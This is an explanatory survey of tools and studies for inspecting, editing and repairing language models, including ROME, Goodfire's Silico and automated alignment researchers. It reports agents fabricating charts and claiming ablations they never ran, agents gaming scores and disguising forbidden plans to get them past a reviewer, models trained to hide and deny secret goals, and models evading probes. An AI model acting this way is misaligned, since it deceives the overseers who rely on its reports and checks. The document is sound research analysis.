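Grids and graphs of this kind are hard to read without training. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that adds written explanations. The application analyses OLMo 2 7B in three ways. A heatmap shows which words of the prompt influenced each word of the answer, a map compares the prompt with known types of task, and a circuit graph traces features through the layers. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, is given each chart with a summary of its data and writes an explanation in plain language.

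Eighteen computer science students tried ELIA for about an hour each. Most were beginners or had some experience with language models. They answered three multiple-choice questions on each of the three pages. Beginners got 95% right on average, the intermediate group 98% and the experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus write in the conference abstract that the system "effectively leveled the playing field".

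The study doesn't support such a strong claim. With 18 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate advantage for experts. The questions were also easy for everyone, which left little room for a difference. Above all, everyone who answered them had the written explanations, so we can't tell from the scores whether the explanations helped. Participants also often relied on the researcher in the room for context.

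Their opinions are more informative. They liked the map of task types, which they could rotate and explore, but found the heatmap confusing. Many felt overwhelmed by the main circuit graph, the most detailed of the three displays.

ELIA checks its explanations, since one that is easy to read can still be wrong. Qwen lists the claims in its text, and a program compares them with the data. The program confirmed between 87% and 100% of the claims, depending on the type of chart. Numerical claims are easy to check this way, but for broader claims, Qwen itself judges whether they are plausible, under fixed rules. In one published example, it approved a statement that would pass for almost any graph: that early layers handle the basic elements of the text. It did so partly because this is "a well-established general principle".

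Eidt and Feldhus also tested the graphs themselves. Switching off the features and paths that ELIA had identified changed the probability of the model's output much more than switching off random ones. The identified parts therefore affect the output, but their labels could still be wrong.

In *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a learner drags a hidden state from one prompt into another, for example from a sentence about a different landmark into "The Colosseum is in the city of", and sees whether the answer changes from Rome. Unlike ELIA's study, the evaluation had a comparison group. Of the 61 non-experts who took part, some used PatchLens and the rest used Transformer Explainer, an existing teaching tool. The comparison of what the two groups knew afterwards was inconclusive.

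### Finding where a model recalls a fact

People who use these tools to locate a fault usually assume they have also found the place to repair it. Researchers have examined this assumption most closely for facts, using a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the three runs with a sentence about a tower in Seattle.

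1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The program saves all the hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the program copies clean values back in at one token and one layer, or a few neighbouring layers.

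The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means the restored values carry enough information about the subject to bring back the answer.

Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contributions at this token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the sentence.

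### Rewriting one fact

If that is right, changing the weights of one such MLP should change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test this. ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations for the subject, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to the hidden state.

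In one example, they made GPT-2 XL treat Pierre Curie, a physicist, as someone who worked in medicine. The program first finds Curie's key, k\*, by averaging the neurons' activations at the end of his name over 50 short random beginnings. It then searches for a value, v\*, that would make the model complete the sentence about his field with "medicine" while changing as little as possible how it continues "Pierre Curie is a". Finally it computes the new weights:

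W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C summarizes which keys commonly occur in Wikipedia text. The added matrix has rank one, which means that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It changes the MLP's output for any key k by

(v\* − Wk\*) · r(k), where r(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

For Curie's own key, r is 1, and the MLP returns exactly v\*. For a key that has nothing in common with Curie's, r is 0 and the output doesn't change. If another physicist's key gives r = 0.2, the MLP's output for that physicist shifts by a fifth of the full change. The formula therefore predicts that side effects are most likely for subjects that the model represents similarly to Curie.

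After the edit, the model wrote that Curie had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. It also wrongly placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, but it had made that mistake before the edit.

To measure such effects, Meng and colleagues collected false statements to which the models initially assigned low probability. The table shows how often a model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, for the edited sentence and for paraphrases, and how often the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects.

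| Model | New answer, edited sentence | New answer, paraphrases | True answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on the statement | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on the statement | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

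Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer taught the models the new statement but damaged what they knew about similar subjects. ROME did far less damage, though scores on similar subjects still fell by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with a more cautious form of fine-tuning, and they tended to find ROME's more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent. An edit also works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark.

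### The best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits generalized best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject. Generalization peaked at layer 18, near the layer with the strongest tracing effect. They took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

Hase and colleagues asked whether the same holds for individual facts. Causal tracing places many facts outside the layers that ROME usually edits. If tracing shows where to intervene, an edit should work better at a layer where tracing has located that particular fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J already knew, edited each one at nine different layers and measured success by

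(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where P is the probability of the new answer. A rise from 0.02 to 0.99, for example, gives a score of 0.99.

The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding the fact's tracing effect raised the figure to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits were actually slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13).

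These percentages call for caution, partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Much of the variation must therefore come from the contrast between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, where the choice of layer left far more variation unexplained, and with scores for paraphrases and similar subjects.

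Because tracing restores a true answer while ROME inserts a false one, they also tried tasks closer to tracing, including erasing facts and strengthening them. Tracing still hardly helped predict how well an edit would work. It helped most when the edit had to bring out the true answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is almost exactly what the restored run does. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer alone.

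### Why both results can hold

Meng and colleagues compared averages across many facts, while Hase and colleagues looked at differences between facts. So tracing effects may be strongest in the middle layers on average, and edits there may work well for nearly every fact, even if the layer with the strongest tracing effect for a particular fact isn't the best place to edit it.

Hase and colleagues also point out that tracing and editing serve different purposes. Tracing finds hidden states that carry information about the answer. Editing requires a place where a change will affect the answer, which can be elsewhere because every layer adds to the same hidden state. Suppose the layers that recall Curie's profession together add 3 units in favour of "physics". An edit at another layer that adds 10 units in favour of "medicine" would change the answer without changing the stored fact.

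Meng and colleagues had suggested that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues similarly hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. They find this puzzling because other research had shown that rearranging a transformer's layers usually badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looks like an override of this kind. Unedited, GPT-2 XL continues "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". The first sign of that answer appears among the model's top ten candidates at layer 39 of 48, and "South" ranks first by layer 42. After Benz and colleagues used ROME at layer 17 to change the answer to Germany, "Germany" ranked first as early as layer 24. If the edit had only replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new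 answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

Tracing was still of some use, because it directed researchers to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues tested only short English sentences and models with at most 6 billion weights, so their results may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or for larger models.

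### Later evidence on where to edit

Benz and colleagues found that the layer identified by tracing can change with the wording of the sentence, which is another reason not to trust tracing for a single fact. They traced "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower using three wordings and got layers 12, 16 and 20. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 14 and 18. The results fell in the same broad region, but someone who has to choose one layer would choose differently depending on the wording. These few examples come from the tool's developers, who call for a more thorough study.

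Training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026) reports that the layer with the strongest effect in Qwen3 shifted from 8 to 14 after the model learned to follow instructions. It still uses tracing, but to choose a range of layers, which is less sensitive to such shifts than a single layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules instead of isolated facts. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and instances of the rule in layers 13 to 15, so the method edits each group separately.

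Work on other kinds of model gives mixed support. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had declined. These figures compare layers, not individual facts, so even the LLaDA result is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found.

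*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) appears to contradict them, but it compares the layers chosen by tracing with a weak alternative, the last three layers. In Gemma 3, editing the traced layers gave better results on four of five measures. The largest gain, on a test of finer-grained generalization, was from 70.9 to 75.0. However, the last layer was also where ROME had failed in GPT-J. A fairer comparison would be with a fixed choice of middle layers for every fact.

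*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) gives some reason to expect a fixed choice of layer to work well. Most of the facts it examined had the same best layer for editing, regardless of their subject matter. A developer could therefore try edits on a sample of facts to find a good layer, then use that layer for the rest.

### A change for one run or a change to the weights

Monitor, the Neuronpedia interface and InTraVisTo all steer the model, so it behaves exactly as before once the user removes the change. ROME changes the weights, so the new fact stays in the model and in every copy of it until someone reverses the edit.

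KnowledgeDebugger combines diagnosis, repair and a check for side effects in one tool. Users can switch off single neurons for one run or turn them up to the highest activation in their layer. They can also queue several weight edits in a chosen order, apply them and watch how the answer develops from layer to layer. The same screen shows the size of the change to the weights and the model's perplexity on a small set of texts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so a sharp rise suggests general damage. Benz and colleagues report only their own case studies and no user tests.

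Steering suits experiments because a mistake does no lasting harm. A developer can also leave it on for every run, as SHIFT does, but it then affects every prompt. Amplifying refusal features, for example, lowered benchmark scores. The extra digit in the InTraVisTo example suggests that a change at one token can also cause a new error a few tokens later in the same answer.

An edit with ROME can be more selective, because it has little effect unless the subject's key appears. On average, edits lowered scores on similar subjects by a few points, but rare edits can do far more damage. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity rose fiftyfold. Earlier research had found that ROME can fail this way when the subject is a single token at the start of the sentence. The denominator in the update formula then leaves its normal range, and the change to the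 weights becomes about a thousand times too large. Edits about Sri Lanka, which is more than one token, and about Germany in the middle of a sentence did not cause this damage. A corrected version of ROME avoids the problem, and the China edit made with it left all the measurements in their normal range.

A person who receives an edited model may not know it was edited. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that because ROME's update is rank-one, it leaves a pattern in the weights that can help identify the edited layer.

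## Agents that inspect and change a model: Silico and automated researchers

In KnowledgeDebugger, a person chose every neuron to switch off and every fact to edit. Some newer systems let an agent make these choices, plan and run experiments, and report the results. One is Silico, a commercial product from the San Francisco start-up Goodfire. *Goodfire launches Silico, a mechanistic interpretability tool for debugging LLMs*, AInauten News' summary of an MIT Technology Review article of 30 April 2026, reports that Silico lets engineers look inside a model and adjust its parameters during training.

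### What a Silico user sees

Goodfire advertises Silico as a "model neuroscientist", an agent that works in a team's shared workspace and learns over time. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, described how people use it. The user asks a question about a model and can leave the agents to work on it for a day or two. She then reads the results, checks the code behind any she doubts, and tells the agents what to do next. Balsam compares her to a lead scientist with a hundred graduate students. The agents move between understanding, diagnosis and refinement as needed, so users hardly need to consider whether to merge these stages, a question some of explAIner's users had raised.

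A subscription costs $1,000 a month and, by Balsam's estimate, covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week.

The agents can change nearly every part of a model. Goodfire's product page lists the training data, the training objective and the architecture, and the interview also describes direct edits to the weights. One user's model had collapsed during training and always began with the same token. Editing the weights restored variety without a new training run. Balsam also says that Goodfire has several times removed half the parameters of a robotics or biology model with no loss of performance. These are company claims, and "no loss" can only refer to the tasks the team tested.

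According to Balsam, agents check a finding in several ways before it reaches the user. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, about the company's earlier experience with such agents, explains why they need to. One agent that couldn't download a dataset drew a chart of the trend it expected to find. Others described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or accepted 100% accuracy that came from a bug. A coding agent can check its program by running a test suite, but a research agent has no equivalent test for its conclusions.

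To address this, Goodfire has a critic agent review each finished experiment, and another agent can watch the work and step in when an agent takes a shortcut. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire still calls human checking the main bottleneck.

*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about a framework called MechEvalAgent, reports a similar problem. Agents claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. The framework checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether rerunning the experiments gives the same results and whether the findings extend to new cases. The speaker warns that researchers don't yet have tools to evaluate the evaluating agents. Silico links results to code, which would expose an invented ablation only if the user opened the links.

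### Training against hallucinations with internal signals

Goodfire documented one repair in detail before it launched Silico. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Google's language model Gemma 3 12B. The experiment tests Goodfire's methods, not Silico's agent.

The repair starts from other researchers' finding that a model's activations often indicate that a claim is false even as the model makes it. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, suggests that training may have rewarded confident answers, or that the part of the network that checks a fact may have little influence on the part that writes the answer. These are guesses, so the diagnosis found a useful signal without establishing the cause of the fault.

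Prasad and colleagues used this signal for reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They trained probes to imitate a fact-checker because checking every claim on the web would have been too slow and expensive.

1. Gemma answers questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, picks out the checkable claims and uses web search to mark each as supported or hallucinated.
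2. From these labels and Gemma's activations, one probe learns to locate claims and another to estimate whether a claim is false.
3. When the second probe raises an alarm, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct the claim. Gemma writes several responses.
4. Two further probes, which have learned to imitate Gemini's verdicts, score the retractions and the corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning changes Gemma's weights to favour responses that score well.

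The reward is a product,

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score,

where the original Gemma judges the first two. A response with a probe score of 0.9 and full marks for relevance earns only 0.09 if its legibility is 0.1, so the model gains little from a correction that nobody can follow.

On 999 held-out questions, the team compared several set-ups with the untrained model working alone.

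| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Untrained model, with probes and corrections inserted into the answer | about 31% |
| Trained model, with probes but corrections kept outside the answer | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and the best of 32 corrections inserted | 58% |

Goodfire advertises a 58% reduction in hallucinations. However, the best baseline for judging the training is the model before this training, with the same probes and inserted corrections. Out of every 100 original hallucinations, about 69 remain with that baseline and 42 with the full system, a further cut of about 39%. A small part of this further cut comes from choosing among 32 responses. Someone who downloaded the trained weights without the probes would get only the 10% reduction.

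Most of the benefit comes from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, which keeps it from basing later claims on an early mistake. The model also writes a little more cautiously, making 59.1 checkable claims per answer instead of 63.6.

The reported reduction in hallucinations also counts retractions as successes, even if the model never supplies the right fact. At test time, the probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. So out of every 100 hallucinations, the model corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and mishandled about 24, and the probes missed the other 44.

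Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes would learn the same mistake and Gemini would mark the result correct. Having people check a random sample of the claims would be a more independent test.

### Side effects and the risk of fooling the probe

Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, roughly 90 times as much. Goodfire also claims "no degradation in standard benchmarks". Nine of the ten benchmarks moved by at most one point, but MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. If the team used the full test of about 14,000 questions, the drop is probably not due to chance. It may be acceptable in exchange for fewer hallucinations, but a report of the repair should mention it.

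Some outsiders object to this kind of training altogether. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the worry that a model trained against a detector will keep its bad behaviour in a form the detector misses, leaving developers without a working detector. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The reward depended only on that text, so the new model couldn't raise it just by changing its own activations.

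The trained model could still have learned phrases that fooled the frozen copy. The improvement in Gemini's grades suggests this didn't happen on a large scale. The reward probes also worked equally well on the trained model's activations, though that comparison used a single training run of 360 steps. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam acknowledges that results elsewhere are mixed and that models sometimes learn to evade a probe.

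### A doctor's correction

Silico is for people who build models, but *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez from January 2026, proposes letting people who only use models request repairs. In a hypothetical example, a family doctor questions a model's diagnosis and asks for the reason. The system reports that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor replies that the assumption doesn't hold for this patient's subgroup.

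An agent then turns her objection into a hypothesis about the network and looks for the features or circuits responsible. It compares several ways of changing them, predicts the side effects of each and permanently applies the least damaging one. It then reports what it changed, whether the change generalizes and what else it affected. For example, the model should still consider iron deficiency in other patients. Barez calls this "a proposed research agenda, not a finished system".

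According to the agenda, the doctor has thereby improved the model for every future patient in the subgroup. This is true only if her rule is medically correct for that subgroup. The agent's final check can test whether the model now applies the rule to similar cases and leaves other cases unchanged, but it can't establish from the network alone whether the rule is correct for patients.

Suppose iron deficiency explains fatigue in 30% of patients generally and 10% in her patient's subgroup. A blood test showing that this patient isn't iron deficient would be weak evidence for her rule, because the same result would occur 70% of the time if the subgroup were no different from anyone else. Among 50 patients from the subgroup, we would expect 15 cases at the general rate and 5 at the lower one, a difference that medical records could reveal. Someone would have to collect those records, preferably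 from other doctors' patients, before the edit was deployed.

In another example from the agenda, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. According to the system, the model overlooked jet lag because it gave too little weight to the flight. The agenda treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis, but jet lag doesn't normally make people breathless, whereas a blood clot in the lungs does. Long flights raise the risk of such a clot, which can be fatal. An edit that favoured jet lag could therefore pass every test of whether the correction had taken effect and still make the model's advice more dangerous.

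A lasting edit also affects patients whose doctors never saw the original conversation. Steering the model for one patient would be less risky. A hospital could save the correction as a proposal until other specialists had compared it with confirmed diagnoses.

### Ten failures and a team of agents

Barez's agent would wait for a person to notice an error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked their agents to mitigate faults that existing benchmarks could measure.

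| Failure | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data or tool output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Stating something the model has internally marked as false, under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
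| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. After another copy of Claude approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. The rules barred agents from using benchmark data or imitating a stronger model's answers.

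The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, as Hase and colleagues had done for edited facts. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that achieved 64% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 16% on another would score √(0.64 × 0.16) = 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 40%. A method scored zero if there was at least one benchmark it failed to improve. The program also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

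Chen and colleagues hid one extra benchmark per failure from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The team then used scores on the hidden benchmark to choose a leading method for each failure, so it needed a different final test. It used Petri, an automated audit in which a language model plays out scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour. The repaired models did better on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimized only one benchmark, the results didn't generalize.

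These repairs needed little understanding of the network and, as with AdaTest, relied on repeated testing rather than a known cause. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer to another. Jailbreaks were the only problem for which agents commonly combined training with an edit to an internal direction, in this case the one linked to refusing requests.

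In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had been optimizing for Petri, so this score is less convincing than the results on the hidden benchmarks.

### Twenty-eight human researchers

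Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The team implemented the ideas and trained each model three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

The paper acknowledges that this isn't a direct comparison. The agents saw their scores and tried again, while the researchers each submitted a method without learning how it performed. The agents' result for each failure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically shifted a score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored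 above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they needed 8.6 hours.

A fairer test would let people revise their methods after seeing scores, or judge the agents by the first method they propose. The existing result does show that agents can search for methods cheaply. Five agents working for 6.4 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost $128 plus computing time, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

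Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs with a human idea. These runs did about as well as 30 runs without one, so people's suggestions didn't help once the agents could test and revise. But people had chosen the failures and benchmarks for every run.

The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. But Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, reviewed their code and confirmed the cheating, so it could have missed the same tricks in all three roles, and the true rate could be higher than 2.4%.

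### Whether looking inside helps agents find faults

An agent can fix a failure only after a person or tool has discovered it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to test discovery. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and to deny it when asked directly. An investigator agent then tried to uncover each model's behaviour with various sets of tools.

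The most effective tools used other language models to generate varied prompts for the suspect model. This is closer to AdaTest, which tests a model from outside, than to Silico, which examines its activations. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which was easier to detect in models that had learned it from synthetic documents than in those that had learned it from demonstrations. Faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may differ from both kinds of planted fault, so the benchmark's ranking of current tools doesn't rule out a larger role for those that examine a model's internals.

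Agents don't always outperform simpler programs, even when they inspect a model's internals. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* examined 50 automatic explanations of sparse autoencoder features and found that 38% failed, for example because they were too broad or wrong. An agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model only matched the scores of Delphi, an existing program. Human experts scored below both. Either the experts were worse at the task, or the score doesn't measure everything that makes an explanation useful to a person.

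A clear label for a neuron would give an agent a better starting point for diagnosing a fault, though the agent would still have to show that the neuron caused it. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claims that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the two directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main function in the language model Qwen3-32B. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but thinks some of the excitement about it is excessive.

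### What the person still understands

Balsam says that researchers with Silico can do in days what used to take months, but he bases this on his own experience, not a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence of speed, since no small team could invent and test 150 methods for each failure in two days.

A person who receives such a repair knows less about it than the users of CNNVis and SHIFT knew about theirs. The expert who used CNNVis could explain why his network had stopped learning, and a user of SHIFT knew which features she had switched off. Someone who takes the winning method from a list of 150 knows that its scores rose and can read the agent's short paper, which describes the method and the reasons for trying it. The agent writes that paper before training, so the paper can't include an explanation of why the method worked. The methods also grew more complicated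 during each run, although the more complicated methods weren't reliably better than simpler ones from the same stage. To understand the winning method, a person could remove its parts one at a time and retrain, which would take half an hour per test.

Goodfire argues that unread experiments do little harm, because researchers can continue related work without them. It contrasts them with agent-written software that has become too complex for people to change. A repaired model is more like the software, because people use it and later repairs build on it, so a misunderstanding can spread.

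This matters most for faults that nobody has measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even honest agents may produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures with good benchmarks. For those failures, a person doesn't need a full explanation if she chooses varied tests, hides some from the agents and examines the winning repair herself. A doctor correcting a single diagnosis has no such hidden test until somebody assembles the patient records.

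## Staged workflows compared with one-shot evaluation

The cases described so far differ in how much of the work one tool covers, and in who or what does it.

| Case | What the user sees | Who names the fault | What changes | Stages that merge | Check on the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNVis | Clusters of neurons, image patches, connections | The developer | Architecture, outside the tool | Understanding and diagnosis | Test error after retraining |
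| ActiVis | Activations for examples and subsets | The developer | Nothing until the developer trains another model | Understanding and diagnosis | None on record |
| explAIner | Graph of operations, heatmaps, saved cards | The developer | Architecture, on the program's advice | None | The same heatmaps on the same image |
| iNNspector | Family tree of models, layers, neurons | The developer | Architecture or settings, in code | Understanding and diagnosis | Comparison of old and new versions |
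| AdaTest | Failing inputs, sorted by topic | Any user who can judge the answers | Weights | Diagnosis and refinement | A new search for failures, separate test data |
| Reveal to Revise | Groups of heatmaps, image parts that matter to a neuron | Developers, ideally with doctors | Weights or activations | None, but the steps repeat | Accuracy with and without the artefact |
| FIND and SHIFT | Texts that activate each feature | A person who knows the task | Activations, then the last layer | All three | Test data on which the shortcut fails |
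| KnowledgeDebugger | Neurons and likely answers, layer by layer | A user who notices a wrong answer | Activations for one run, or weights | Diagnosis and refinement | Perplexity, size of the weight change |
| Silico | Agents' reports, linked to code | The agents, starting from a user's question | Data, objective, architecture or weights | All three | A critic agent, then the user |
| Chen and colleagues' agents | Scores and short papers | Researchers, by choosing benchmarks | Weights | None, as agents only refine | A hidden benchmark and an automated audit |

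Many of the checks in the last column are one-shot tests, and staged workflows use such tests too. The comparison is therefore between a team that sees only scores and a team that also examines the network between tests. This examination helps only if the people looking at the display find the right fault.

The studies described here provide evidence about diagnosis but little about whether staged work leads to better networks, because none compared the finished models of a team that worked in stages with those of a team that used one-shot evaluation.

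### Eighteen practitioners and a bird classifier

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a faulty network that sorted photographs into ten bird species. According to the brief, an intern had built the network and left, and the participant had to decide whether the company could release it. Six participants had little or no experience with image models, five had up to four years and seven had more.

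The researchers had planted the faults through their choice of photographs. Every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other bird appeared with one. Some test pictures of the species had no cactus, so the network made visible mistakes. Other shortcuts caused no mistakes. For example, the network recognized hooded mergansers by the water around them, but the test pictures showed water too.

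Participants could start from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network predicted each species for each true species. They could also view heatmaps and a list of features described in words, such as "cactus", showing how often the network used each feature and how often it was right when it did. They received one point for naming a fault and suggesting a sensible remedy, and half a point for naming a fault alone.

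Two thirds of the participants identified bugs. The average was 3.5 bugs and the highest was 7. It's hard to say how much the interface contributed, because nobody worked without it. After free exploration, the researchers also raised four specific failures with each participant, so the average may include bugs that people would not have looked for on their own. The charts leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs, and it isn't clear whether the average does too.

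The faults people missed are more informative. Users concentrated on wrong predictions and didn't think to look for faults behind correct ones unless the researchers prompted them. A few noticed such a fault by accident, when the heatmaps beside a mistake highlighted the background in pictures the network had classified correctly. An accuracy score can't reveal shortcuts that cause no errors on the test set, and most users of the interface didn't look for them either.

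Participants also drew wrong conclusions. Some assumed that any feature the network used in a correct prediction must be a proper one, and then judged the features behind its mistakes irrelevant. One decided from a few images that the network relied too much on colour, found other images that seemed to confirm this, and stopped searching.

Correct diagnoses, though, often led to specific remedies. Participants saw that the network confused female pine grosbeaks with American goldfinches because the females are yellow while the males are red, and they proposed treating the two sexes as separate classes. They would have been unlikely to think of this from an accuracy figure alone.

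### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

The bird study did not settle whether people do better with explanations than without. Julius Adebayo and his co-authors studied this question in two experiments. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 54 people played quality testers at an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the company should sell the model.

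The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background, and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels, depending on the type of heatmap. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong. Some people still recommended the model that relied on the background. Most of them had noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but were unsure what to do about it.

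Everyone in this experiment saw heatmaps, whereas Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included a control group that saw only the predictions. They told some of their 200 participants that the model might rely on shortcuts and did not tell the others. About half the participants had trained a model before.

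The study compared three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps, TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a predefined concept such as stripes, and the third method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
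|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

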